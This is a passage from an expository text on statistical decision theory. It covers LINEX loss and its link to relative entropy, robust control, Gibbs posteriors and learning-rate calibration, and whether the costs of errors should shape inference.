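Each value's probability is therefore multiplied by the exponential of a times the error that d* would make there. The relative entropy from P to P_a is the average under P of the negative logarithm of this ratio:

KL(P‖P_a) = E[−aΔ] = a(E[θ] − d*)

With b = 1, the right-hand side is the minimum expected LINEX loss derived earlier. So the best estimate has an expected loss equal to the relative entropy between the belief and its tilted version.

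For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², completing the square showed that tilting lowers the mean by aσ² and leaves the variance alone. The relative entropy between normal distributions with equal variances is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², which gives

(aσ²)²/(2σ²) = a²σ²/2

as before. The table repeats the check for the three-point belief with a = 1, where d* is about 0.634.

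| Value of θ | Probability | Tilted probability | LINEX loss at d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.754 | 0.251 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.243 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 3.379 |

The average loss is 0.966, and so is the relative entropy. Nearly all of it comes from the value 5, whose probability falls from 25% to 0.3%. This tilt differs from Patton and Timmermann's change of probabilities in the previous section, which makes the average error zero. Under this tilt, θ averages 0.26, so d* is still too high on average.

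Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, treat the smallest expected loss as a measure of spread. They start from a measure of error, subtract the constant that makes it smallest, and call what is left the deviation. Root-mean-square error gives the standard deviation. For LINEX the deviation is

log E[e^{−a(θ − E[θ])}]

It is zero only if θ is certain.

### The LINEX estimate as a cautious mean

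When a is positive, the LINEX estimate is also the solution of a different problem:

d* = min over Q of { E_Q[θ] + KL(Q‖P)/a }

Here Q ranges over all distributions, and E_Q is the average under Q. Somebody who distrusts P looks for a Q that makes θ lower on average, but incurs a penalty of 1/a for each unit of relative entropy from P. The estimate is the lowest possible sum of the average and the penalty.

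To prove this, compare an arbitrary Q with the tilted belief P_a. Substituting the formula for p_a into the definition of relative entropy gives

KL(Q‖P_a) = KL(Q‖P) + aE_Q[θ] − ad*

Dividing by a and rearranging,

E_Q[θ] + KL(Q‖P)/a = d* + KL(Q‖P_a)/a

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is P_a. The minimum is therefore d*.

In this example, the normal belief has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, a = 0.1, and Q has the same standard deviation but a lower mean.

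| Mean of Q | Relative entropy from P | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 96.25 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 5 | 95 |
| 85 | 1.125 | 11.25 | 96.25 |
| 80 | 2 | 20 | 100 |

The lowest total is 95, which matches μ − aσ²/2. The most damaging distribution, which is the tilted one, has a mean of 90, but the estimate is 95 because it includes the penalty. Reporting the tilted mean as the estimate would make the correction twice as large as it should be.

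As a grows, the penalty for departing from P shrinks, so the estimate moves from the mean towards the lowest possible value of θ. If a is negative, the estimate is instead the maximum over Q of E_Q[θ] − KL(Q‖P)/|a|.

This formula also explains the infinite losses under Student's t distribution. Suppose Q is formed by moving a probability of 1/√N to the region N units below the centre. The average falls by about √N, but the penalty goes to zero as N grows, because the t distribution's density falls only as a power of N. The total therefore has no lower limit. Under a normal belief, the penalty for the same move keeps growing with N.

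Other penalties are possible. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, show that within a broad class, only relative entropy and its constant multiples add up across independent problems. (They use the same minimization, with a loss on the data in place of θ, to obtain the Gibbs posteriors of the next section.) LINEX estimates also add up. If the beliefs about the values of two houses are independent, the estimate of their total value is the sum of the separate estimates. Quantiles don't add up this way. Under the three-point belief the 1/3 quantile is 0, but the 1/3 quantile of the sum of two independent quantities with that belief is 1.

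### Risk-sensitive control and robustness

Control theory studies decisions made in sequence, such as steering a ship or setting interest rates, when the cost C of a plan is uncertain. The usual aim is to minimize E[C]. Whittle (1994) instead adopts an exponential function of cost, which ranks plans in the same order as

(1/a) log E[e^{aC}]

If θ is the negative of the cost, this criterion equals −d*, the LINEX estimate with its sign reversed. Suppose two plans have normally distributed costs, the first with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the second with mean 103 and standard deviation 2. With a = 0.1, the criterion is 105 for the first plan and 103.2 for the second, so a risk-sensitive controller chooses the second, whose cost is higher on average but more predictable.

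Whittle shows that a version of certainty equivalence still holds. In the ordinary theory, certainty equivalence means that the controller can estimate the unknown state of the system and then act as if the estimate were exact. Christoffersen and Diebold connect this work with their own forecasts, and with an economic model in which Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini gave people risk-sensitive preferences. People in that model can still predict first and then decide, but they predict with distorted probabilities. For a normal outcome, tilting the distribution by a/2 gives a distorted distribution whose mean is the LINEX forecast, which is 95 in the example above.

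The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the interpretation in which someone distrusts P. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who has a model but fears that the data come from a distorted version of it. The paper uses relative entropy to limit the distortions and treats the choice as a game against an opponent who picks the most harmful distortion. In the table above, the opponent picks a mean of 90.

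The limit on the opponent can be a price or a budget. Grechuk and colleagues discuss the entropic value-at-risk, which allows every distribution within a fixed relative entropy β of P. For a normal belief, the lowest mean under such a budget is

μ − σ√(2β)

This correction is a fixed number of standard deviations, as it is under the homogeneous losses described earlier.

The correction also depends on which part of the model the decision maker distrusts. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes uncertainty about the prior from the fear that the statistical model is wrong. Suppose a house's predicted price has a variance of 100, of which 25 comes from uncertainty about its typical value and 75 from random variation between sales. With a = 0.1, the full correction is 5. If the decision maker distrusts only her belief about the typical value, the correction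 is 1.25.

A robust decision maker and a tax assessor can therefore use the same formula for different reasons. For the assessor, a describes the cost of appeals, which records of past disputes could help to estimate. For the robust decision maker, a describes how much she distrusts P. Evidence about one doesn't help to estimate the other, and if a single a is used for both, readers can't tell which of them produced the correction.

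### Every loss has its own entropy

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define an entropy for any decision problem. It is the smallest expected loss that someone with belief P can achieve:

H_L(P) = min over d of E[L(θ, d)]

The decision d can be a whole distribution q instead of a number. If the loss is then −log q(θ), the best choice is q = P and the smallest expected loss is Shannon's entropy. Under squared error, the smallest expected loss is the variance. Under a loss that is 0 for an exactly right answer and 1 for any other, it is one minus the highest probability.

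The table compares the three-point belief with a second belief, in which θ is equally likely to be 0 or 5. The Brier score in the second row is the squared distance between the announced probabilities and the outcome.

| Loss | Smallest expected loss, three-point belief | Smallest expected loss, 0 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 |
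| Absolute error | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| Squared error | 4.04 | 6.25 |
| LINEX, a = 1 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| LINEX, a = −1 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The three-point belief is more uncertain by the measures in the first three rows, which don't depend on the distance between values. Absolute and squared error reverse the order. Under LINEX, the order depends on the sign of a. When LINEX penalizes underestimates more, the three-point belief is more uncertain because its estimate has to allow for an unlikely 5.

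Grünwald and Dawid point out that these entropies are all concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two beliefs is at least the average of their entropies. New data therefore never raise the smallest expected loss on average, although a particular observation can. Under LINEX, the whole reduction in expected loss appears as a change in the average estimate, because the posterior means average to the prior mean. Suppose the belief is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and a is 0.1. A measurement with a standard deviation of 10 then raises the estimate from 95 to an average of 97.5 and lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25.

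Each loss also has its own version of relative entropy, the extra expected loss from acting on belief Q when P is right. For logarithmic loss, this is KL(P‖Q). For LINEX, it is the LINEX loss of the gap between the estimates that P and Q lead to, so it is zero whenever those estimates are the same, even if P and Q are very different. The relative entropy in the earlier identity compares P only with its tilted version, so it doesn't measure the extra loss from acting on some other belief.

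When a distribution is only partly known, the maximum-entropy principle is to choose the one with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the known facts. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under fairly general conditions, maximising the generalised entropy defined by the decision maker's own loss instead leads to the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

For example, suppose we know only that θ lies between 0 and 5 and has a mean of 2.5. The distribution with the highest Shannon entropy is uniform, and under it the LINEX estimate with a = 1 is 1.62. The distribution with the highest LINEX entropy puts half the probability at each end, because e^{−θ} is convex and its average is largest when θ takes extreme values. Under that distribution, the estimate is 0.69. If the two-ended distribution is true, the expected loss is 2.42 for an estimate of 1.62 and 1.81 for an estimate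 of 0.69. If the uniform distribution is true, 1.62 is the better estimate. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to guard against the worst case, and they warn that rules for doing so have their own problems.

### When relative entropy is a real cost

For some people, the loss from a wrong estimate does equal a relative entropy. Grünwald and Dawid mention coding and Kelly gambling, in which a gambler divides all his wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. If he uses the wrong probabilities, the logarithm of his wealth grows more slowly, by KL(true‖estimated) per bet. A gambler who bets on exponentially distributed lifetimes and misjudges their mean θ as δ therefore loses θ/δ − log(θ/δ) − 1 of this growth per bet. In terms of the error log δ − log θ, this is LINEX with a = −1, the opposite sign to the loss that James and Stein used. So even where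 relative entropy is the right loss, which error is worse depends on how the estimate is used.

None of these identities makes LINEX the right loss for a tax assessor, whose errors cost revenue and legal fees. The results for the smallest expected loss and the cautious mean hold for every positive a for which the average is finite, so they do not determine which value of a to use. Every loss has a generalised entropy, so having one is not a reason to choose LINEX. If the town abolished appeals, the entropy of the assessor's beliefs about house prices would not change, but she would no longer have a reason to lower her valuations.

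## Using a loss to fit models and update beliefs

In the usual order, an assessor first works out from the data what a house is probably worth, then uses a loss function to decide which number to report. Some statisticians use the loss earlier, to fit or select a model, or they replace the likelihood with it, so that the probabilities themselves depend on the loss.

The three measurements 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a sample variance of 7. If the measurement errors are normal with known variance 7, and the prior carries little information, the posterior for the true mean is centred on 3 with variance 7/3. Under LINEX with a = 1, the best estimate is then 3 − 7/6 ≈ 1.83.

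Someone who fits with LINEX skips the posterior and looks for the value θ with the smallest total loss on the data themselves:

Σᵢ (e^{θ − xᵢ} − (θ − xᵢ) − 1)

Setting the slope to zero gives

θ̂ = −log[(e^{−1} + e^{−2} + e^{−6})/3] ≈ −log 0.1686 ≈ 1.78

This is the formula for the LINEX estimate with the three data points in place of the posterior. The two answers are close only by accident, and they differ more when the same values recur in a larger sample.

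| | 3 measurements | 300 measurements in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| LINEX estimate from the posterior | 1.83 | 2.99 |
| LINEX fit | 1.78 | 1.78 |

An estimate taken from a finished posterior still aims at the mean, because the LINEX correction shrinks as data accumulate, as *Invariant Measures as Estimators* shows. Fitting with LINEX changes the target. With unlimited data, the fit approaches

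−(1/a) log E[e^{−ax}]

which is the best LINEX forecast of a new measurement. Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, define a parameter in just this way, as the value that minimises expected loss over the true distribution of the data. They warn that a posterior for such a value is generally of little practical use unless the value means something in the process that generated the data. A best forecast does mean something to the person whose costs went into it, but a scientist who wants to know the average should not fit with LINEX.

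The fit doesn't assume normal errors, but it needs a lot of data. If the measurements were normal with mean 3 and variance 7, the target would be −0.5, far from 1.78. Half of the average of e^{−x} would come from measurements below −4, which occur about once in 245 draws.

### LINEX regression

The same idea extends to a regression, where the fitted value for each case is a combination x′β of its characteristics. With Δᵢ = xᵢ′β − yᵢ, LINEX regression chooses the coefficients that minimise total LINEX loss, and they satisfy

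Σᵢ (e^{aΔᵢ} − 1)xᵢ = 0

Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every characteristic. LINEX regression instead makes e^{aΔ} − 1 uncorrelated with every characteristic, and the two methods coincide as a approaches zero. If the regression has an intercept, e^{aΔ} averages exactly one over the sample.

When the errors have the same distribution for every house, the loss affects only the intercept in large samples. When their variance changes, the slopes change too. Suppose the average price is 10 + 2x, the errors are normal with variance 1 + x, and a = 1. The LINEX line is then

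10 + 2x − (1 + x)/2 = 9.5 + 1.5x

An extra unit of x raises the average price by 2, but it also makes the price more uncertain, so the best LINEX forecast rises by only 1.5. It would therefore be a mistake to read 1.5 as the effect of x on the average price.

Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, turns the loss into a probability distribution for the errors, proportional to e^{−L(Δ)}. One can then estimate a from the data by maximum likelihood. But a then describes how the errors are distributed, and the data contain no information about how much harm errors do. If the scale b is 1, as in Tsionas's Bayesian analysis, the estimated size of a measures only the spread of the errors, because their standard deviation is about 1.28/|a| and their skewness does not depend on |a|.

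Tsionas applies the method to data on how management practices affect firms' sales. Least squares gives a coefficient of 0.076 on an index of management quality, with a standard error of 0.009. With the LINEX parameter a fixed at 5, the coefficient is 0.072 with a standard error of 0.055, which Tsionas takes as a reason to doubt that the index matters. These results are hard to trust because LINEX at a = 0.1 is practically squared error for errors of this size, yet the reported coefficient there is 0.059, further from the least squares estimate than the coefficient at a = 5.

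A second application forecasts the volatility of Johnson & Johnson shares within one trading day. The root-mean-square error is 0.041 with LINEX errors, 0.032 with double LINEX and 0.055 with least squares. This measure treats over- and under-prediction alike, so the figures show at most that skewed errors describe the data better. The comparison also contains a mistake. The mean absolute error for least squares is given as 0.067, but mean absolute error cannot exceed root-mean-square error for the same set of errors.

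### Choosing a model for one question

A loss can also help choose between models without changing what they estimate. *Focused Information Criteria* (Claeskens and Hjort, 2026) reviews a method that starts from one quantity of interest, the focus, such as one patient's risk of a disease. Each candidate model gives its own estimate of the focus, and larger models tend to give estimates with less bias but more variance. The focused information criterion (FIC) estimates the squared bias and the variance for each model, adds them, and selects the model with the smallest total.

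The usual Akaike criterion (AIC) picks one model for all purposes. In a study of 691 people with diabetes, Claeskens and Hjort compared 32 models of the risk of serious eye disease. AIC chose a model that included pulse rate and protein in the urine. They also applied the FIC separately to four types of patient. It chose the same variables as AIC for the two types with protein in their urine, but its best model was not the same for all four types.

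Replacing squared error with LINEX makes the direction of the bias matter. If an estimate has bias m and variance v, and its errors are roughly normal, its LINEX risk with b = 1 is

e^{am + a²v/2} − am − 1

Consider a large model with no bias and a small one whose variance is half as big.

| Model | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | LINEX risk, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
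| Small, estimates too high | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Small, estimates too low | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

Squared error favours the small model in both cases. LINEX favours it only if its bias is in the direction that LINEX penalises less. Claeskens and Hjort suggest a negative value of a for flood levels, which would favour models that overestimate them.

They apply LINEX to √n times the error, as does some of the large-sample theory discussed earlier. An engineer whose costs imply a value of a for the error itself should therefore enter a/√n. As the sample size n grows, a/√n goes to zero and the ranking approaches the one based on mean squared error.

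The FIC estimates a model's bias using a wider model that stands in for the truth, so its ranking depends on which wide model is chosen. When researchers used the FIC to study the body condition of minke whales, an international scientific committee took a long time to agree on the wide model because the answer had consequences for whaling quotas. Claeskens and Hjort also warn that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow after any such model selection, because the same data were used to choose the model and to fit it.

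### The Gibbs posterior

A more radical use of a loss is to replace the likelihood with it. Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possible data set under every value of θ, but someone who only wants to learn about a median may have no idea what the rest of the distribution looks like. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose connecting θ to the data through a loss instead. For a median, the loss on each observation x is |θ − x|.

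Write L(θ) for the total loss of θ on the data and π for the prior. Bissiri and colleagues treat the choice of a new distribution Q as a decision with two costs. One is the expected loss E_Q[L(θ)], which is low when Q favours values that fit the data. The other is the relative entropy from the prior, which is low when Q stays close to π. With a positive number η to set their relative weight, the aim is to minimise

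E_Q[L(θ)] + KL(Q‖π)/η

The solution is the Gibbs posterior:

q(θ) = π(θ)e^{−ηL(θ)}/Z, where Z = ∫ π(θ)e^{−ηL(θ)} dθ

The proof follows the one for the LINEX estimate as a cautious mean. Substituting q into the definition of relative entropy gives

KL(Q‖q) = KL(Q‖π) + ηE_Q[L(θ)] + log Z

and therefore

E_Q[L(θ)] + KL(Q‖π)/η = KL(Q‖q)/η − (log Z)/η

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = q. If the loss is −log p(x | θ) and η is 1, then e^{−L(θ)} is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

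Suppose the measurements are 1, 2 and 6, and the median is a whole number from 1 to 6, with each value equally likely beforehand. The last three columns give the Gibbs posterior for different values of η.

| Possible median | Total absolute error | η = 0.25 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
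| 5 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The most probable value is 2 in every column, but the strength of the conclusion depends entirely on η.

### Why the penalty is relative entropy

Many other penalties would also keep the new distribution near the prior. Bissiri and colleagues rule them out with a coherence requirement: updating on one observation and then on another must give the same result as updating on both together. If ψ is the updating rule,

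ψ(ℓ(θ, x₂), ψ(ℓ(θ, x₁), π)) = ψ(ℓ(θ, x₁) + ℓ(θ, x₂), π)

The Gibbs posterior meets this requirement because multiplying by e^{−ηℓ₁} and then by e^{−ηℓ₂} is the same as multiplying by e^{−η(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)}.

An example shows how another penalty fails. Replace relative entropy with half the squared relative change in each probability, averaged over the prior, and set η to 1. The rule then becomes

new probability = old probability × (1 + average loss − own loss)

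Two values each start with probability 0.5, and each of two observations gives them losses of 0 and 0.4. Updating after each observation raises the first value's probability to 0.6 and then to 0.696. Updating once on the combined losses of 0 and 0.8 raises it to 0.7. The difference is small, but it means that the conclusion depends on whether the observations are processed separately or together. With relative entropy, the probability is 0.690 either way.

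Bissiri and colleagues conclude that relative entropy is the only coherent choice within a broad class of divergences. Their argument is convincing if one accepts its premise that a valid update exists and depends only on the prior and the loss. They defend this premise by saying that "updating beliefs is mandatory". A sceptic can accept the mathematics and reply that, without a probability model, a loss gives no reason to believe anything in particular.

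### Setting the learning rate

The number η is called the learning rate. At η = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as η grows the posterior concentrates on the value that fits the data best. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't need a learning rate because a log-likelihood has its own scale, but the scale of any other loss is arbitrary. For example, recording errors in cents instead of dollars multiplies a loss based on absolute error by 100, and the posterior becomes far too narrow unless η is divided by 100.

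With squared error loss, (θ − x)², and a flat prior, the Gibbs posterior for the three measurements is normal with mean 3 and variance 1/(2ηn). At η = 1 its standard deviation is 0.41, whereas the standard error of the mean is 1.53 if the true variance is 7. A 95% interval from this posterior would contain the true mean only about 40% of the time. Setting η to 1/(2 × 7) ≈ 0.07 corrects the interval's width.

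Bissiri and colleagues get the same value in a different way. They suggest choosing η so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior, where the prior's loss is how far log π falls below its peak. For a normal prior and squared error, this gives η = 1/(2σ²). They advise against the rule when the prior is flat, because the prior's expected loss is then zero.

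They offer several other rules and endorse none of them. In one illustration they group 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. The loss is the squared distance of each vote share from its group's average, so they don't have to specify how votes are distributed. They set η by judging how strongly a grouping of a given statistical significance should persuade them. Two versions of that judgement gave 0.0036 and 0.0012, which they call "quite stable". However, tripling η cubes the relative odds from the data, so 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1.

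Most later work judges η by how often the resulting intervals contain the true value. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, explain why an arbitrary η fails this test. For a single parameter and a large sample,

variance of the Gibbs posterior ≈ 1/(ηnH)  
variance of the estimate over repeated samples ≈ J/(nH²)

where H is the average curvature of the loss at its minimum and J is the variance of its slope. The two agree when η = H/J. For a LINEX fit, this works out as

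η = 1/(b Var(e^{aΔ}))

With normal data and b = 1, the right value of η is about 0.58 when aσ is 1 and about 0.0001 when aσ is 3, so no default could serve both cases. With several parameters there may be no right value, because η widens or narrows all the intervals together, and some may need widening while others need narrowing.

Methods differ in how they find η from data:

- Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, give the observations random weights, minimise the weighted loss, and repeat. They then choose η so that the Gibbs posterior carries the same information in large samples as the resulting collection of estimates.
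- Syring and Martin's method, from 2019, resamples the data many times and adjusts η until the intervals have the right coverage. This is slow, because it recomputes the posterior for each resampled data set. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, avoids much of the work by reweighting draws from posteriors already computed.
- Holmes and Walker match the information that the Gibbs update is expected to gain with the gain from an ordinary Bayesian update, as *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains.
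- *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) estimates how much the posterior mean would vary between samples from its sensitivity to each observation's weight, and sets the posterior variance equal to that.

The choice of η affects the width of intervals much more than their location. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that when the loss targets a quantile, the peak of the posterior targets the same quantile for any η. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested the effect on width by multiplying a calibrated η by factors from a quarter to four. Lower values made the intervals too wide, and higher values made them miss the truth much too often.

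Calibrating η can make the posterior depend on whether the updating is done in one step or two. If an analyst computes η₁ from the first batch of data and η₂ from all of it, updating in two steps weights the losses as η₁L₁ + η₂L₂, while updating once gives η₂(L₁ + L₂). Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that every existing method that aims for calibrated intervals, including their own, gives up coherence in Bissiri's sense, which is the property that singles out the Gibbs form.

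Frazier and colleagues build a new loss from the slope of the old one, divided by its estimated standard error, so that they don't have to choose η. Multiplying the original loss by 100 multiplies the slope and its standard error by 100, so the ratio stays the same and η can be 1. Instead of using a Gibbs posterior, Luo and colleagues give the data random weights that sum to one, find the θ that minimises the weighted loss, and treat the results of many repetitions as the posterior. For a LINEX fit to 1, 2 and 6, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give θ = 1.49. In this simple version every draw lies between 1 and 6, so the posterior from these three observations gives no probability to values outside that range.

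### When a loss-based posterior is an ordinary one

Bissiri and colleagues call their result a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that it is an ordinary Bayesian posterior if and only if the loss has the form

ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/η) log p_θ(x) + c(x)

for some family of probability distributions p_θ and some function c of the data alone. The proof is short. For the Gibbs update to match Bayes' rule at a given x, e^{−ηℓ(θ, x)} must be proportional to p_θ(x) as θ varies, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

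They also give a practical test. Integrate e^{−ηℓ(θ, x)} over all possible data:

A(θ) = ∫ e^{−ηℓ(θ, x)} dx

If A is finite and the same for every θ, dividing e^{−ηℓ} by A gives a proper likelihood, and the update is ordinary Bayes. McAlinn and Takanashi also state the converse, that every ordinary posterior meets this condition, but this overlooks the term c(x). For example, adding x to the squared-error loss makes A depend on θ but leaves the posterior unchanged. A loss that fails the condition may therefore still give an ordinary posterior, so it needs further checking before it is ruled out.

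LINEX passes. When the loss depends only on Δ = θ − x, changing the variable of integration from x to Δ removes θ:

A = ∫ e^{−ηb(e^{aΔ} − aΔ − 1)} dΔ

Tsionas gives the integral in closed form. With τ = ηb, the density of the error is

f(Δ) = (|a|τ^τ/Γ(τ)) e^{−τ(e^{aΔ} − aΔ)}

where Γ is the gamma function. Under this density e^{aΔ} has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/τ, so the errors follow a log-gamma distribution. When τ is 1, as it is for η = 1 and b = 1, e^{aΔ} is exponentially distributed and the errors are of the Gumbel type, which hydrologists use for the highest flood of a year. For positive a, the data have a long upper tail. The most probable observation is θ itself, and the average observation is 0.577/a higher.

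Updating with LINEX loss in θ − x is the same as using Bayes' rule with log-gamma errors, because the normalizing constant doesn't depend on θ. This is true of the constant for every loss that depends only on the difference.

| Loss in θ − x | Error distribution it implies |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Normal |
| Absolute error | Laplace (two exponentials back to back) |
| Two-slope linear | Laplace with unequal sides |
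| LINEX | Log-gamma |
| Bounded LINEX | None, because the integral is infinite |

An update that passes the test is formally Bayesian, but the distribution it implies may still be unrealistic. Cain and Janssen's estate agent had costs that matched a = 0.0000212 per dollar. With τ = 1, that value implies house-price errors with a standard deviation of about $60,500, but the actual figure was $8,498. Raising τ to about 31 gives the right spread and a nearly normal distribution. However, the right τ can't be inferred from the agent's costs, and there is no reason for the skewness of house prices to match the asymmetry of an agent's losses.

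An analyst can also count the asymmetry twice. With a flat prior, a = 1 and τ = 1, the LINEX update on the observations 1, 2 and 6 gives a posterior that peaks at 1.78 and has a mean of 1.60. The LINEX estimate from that posterior is 1.37. This estimate is correct if the analyst believes the errors are log-gamma and also considers overestimates of θ worse than underestimates. But if the analyst used LINEX in the update only because overestimates are worse, the estimate corrects for that a second time.

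McAlinn and Takanashi's example of a loss that fails concerns a scale parameter. For data centred on zero, take

ℓ(σ, y) = y²/(2σ²)

Then A(σ) = σ√(2π/η), which depends on σ. Adding a term that depends only on the data cannot fix this, because the only distribution that would make the integral equal for every σ puts all its probability on y = 0. The loss lacks the log σ term that the normal log-likelihood has for each observation. Without that term, the total loss on the observations 1, 2 and 6 is 20.5 at σ = 1, 0.205 at σ = 10 and 0.002 at σ = 100, so the update favours a larger σ whatever the data are. When the term is included, the best value of σ for these observations is 3.7.

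### Reading the result as a decision rule

McAlinn and Takanashi say that when no likelihood fits, the Gibbs posterior is a decision rule rather than a belief. Its probabilities are weights for choosing an action at random, and the prior is a default rule that the user is reluctant to depart from. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, similarly use loss-based weights to plan experiments. They give less weight to outcomes they suspect are contaminated, and note that the weights need not match how likely they think those outcomes are.

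Someone who cares only about expected loss has no reason to choose at random and should put all the weight on the value with the smallest loss, since spreading it out cannot lower the average. McAlinn and Takanashi show that this follows from the standard axioms of expected utility, applied to mixtures of decision rules. Justifying a spread-out Gibbs posterior therefore requires a preference for staying near the default as well as a dislike of loss.

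They set out four axioms for such preferences:

- The user can rank all distributions consistently, and the ranking has no sudden jumps.
- Other things equal, a lower expected loss is better.
- Learning from data in batches leads to the same preferences as learning from all of it at once.
- If a problem splits into independent parts whose losses add up, the best rule treats the parts separately.

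The derivation relies mostly on the last axiom. Suppose an assessor values two houses, her default rule treats them as independent, and her total loss is the sum of the two losses. Her rule for one house should not depend on her rule for the other. As noted earlier, only relative entropy and its multiples add up across independent problems, so the Gibbs posterior follows.

The axioms establish less than they seem to, because McAlinn and Takanashi assume from the start that the user minimises expected loss plus a penalty from a particular family. The axioms only select a member of that family. McAlinn and Takanashi also say that separability is unreasonable for rankings, networks and dependent time series, where the parts of a problem affect each other. The randomised-rule interpretation suits a program that draws its action at random, but it fits less well with the research on learning rates.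 That research is mostly about making intervals contain the truth, which a randomised rule does not require.

### Comparing models without a likelihood

The distinction between beliefs and decision rules matters when comparing two models. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the constant Z is the probability that a model assigned to the data before they were observed. The ratio of the two models' values of Z, called the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other.

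In a loss-based update, the normalizing constant Z has no fixed value, because adding c(x) to the loss multiplies Z by e^{−ηc(x)} but leaves the posterior unchanged. The −1 at the end of the LINEX formula is such a term. With 100 observations and ηb = 1, dropping it shrinks Z by a factor of about 10⁴³. If the rival model uses a different loss, this can reverse the comparison based on Z.

The objection doesn't apply when both sides use the same loss, because terms that depend only on the data then cancel. Bissiri and colleagues computed these "general Bayes factors" for 15,608 genetic markers in 918 people with colon cancer, comparing an effect of any size with an effect of zero. Their loss used only the order in which patients died. The results broadly agreed with conventional tests, especially for the strongest markers. General Bayes factors still depend on the learning rate η, so a badly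 calibrated η would exaggerate or understate the evidence.

McAlinn and Takanashi consider subtracting the smallest achievable loss from each model's loss. This fixes the value of Z but also removes the difference in how well the models fit, which is most of what a comparison is meant to measure. They instead recommend judging models by their forecasts, which means predicting each observation from the earlier ones, scoring every model's predictions with the same rule, and adding up each model's scores. Terms that depend only on the data don't affect this total because they don't change the posterior that produces the forecasts.

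## Should the consequences of errors drive inference?

The methods in the previous section give costs a growing role in inference, up to replacing the likelihood with a loss. The argument for giving costs any role at all is short:

1. People use estimates and forecasts to decide what to do.
2. Errors in opposite directions often cost them different amounts.
3. A rational person chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

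Statisticians have drawn three conclusions from this, and the premises don't support them equally. The most modest is that the consequences of errors should determine the number an analyst reports. A stronger one is that they should determine which model she fits to the data, and the strongest is that they should determine what she believes.

### What each conclusion needs

The losses from errors should determine the reported number only if the person who reports it and the people who act on it face the same losses, and those people use the number directly. A tax assessor comes close to meeting these conditions, because the town taxes each house on her valuation. A national statistical office does not, because its readers use the same figure for many purposes.

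Costs should determine the fitted model only if there is also a reason not to fit an ordinary model first and apply the loss afterwards. Granger gives a theorem that makes such a reason hard to find. For every cost function, a forecaster who uses the true predictive distribution has an expected cost at least as low as one who uses an approximation. Fitting with the loss can therefore help only if the ordinary model is wrong or there are too few data to estimate it well.

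Even then the gain may be small. In the earlier example that mixed calm and turbulent days, choosing the constant correction to minimize LINEX loss, instead of calculating it from the average variance, lowers the average loss only from 0.603 to 0.598. Modelling the changing variance lowers it to 0.50, so improving the model helps far more in this example than fitting a misspecified model with LINEX loss.

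Costs can set beliefs only if the harm an error would do is a reason to think the error more or less probable, and the premises provide no such reason. Expected loss weights each loss by a probability, so the probabilities have to come from somewhere other than the losses. In Savage's 1954 theory, the usual foundation for the third premise, someone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if she had one set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities. McAlinn and Takanashi add that if she also wants her choices after seeing data to match her earlier plans, she must update by Bayes' rule, which does not involve utilities.

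A single reported estimate is not enough to tell whether somebody has mixed their beliefs with the consequences of errors, because multiplying the loss by a weight w(θ) has the same effect on the best estimate as multiplying the prior by w(θ), as Spanos (2012) describes in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*. Suppose Ann's belief about θ is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and she considers errors more serious when the true value is low. Her loss is squared error times e^{−0.1θ}, and her best estimate is 90. Beth uses ordinary squared error and has a belief centred on 90 with the same spread, so she also reports 90.

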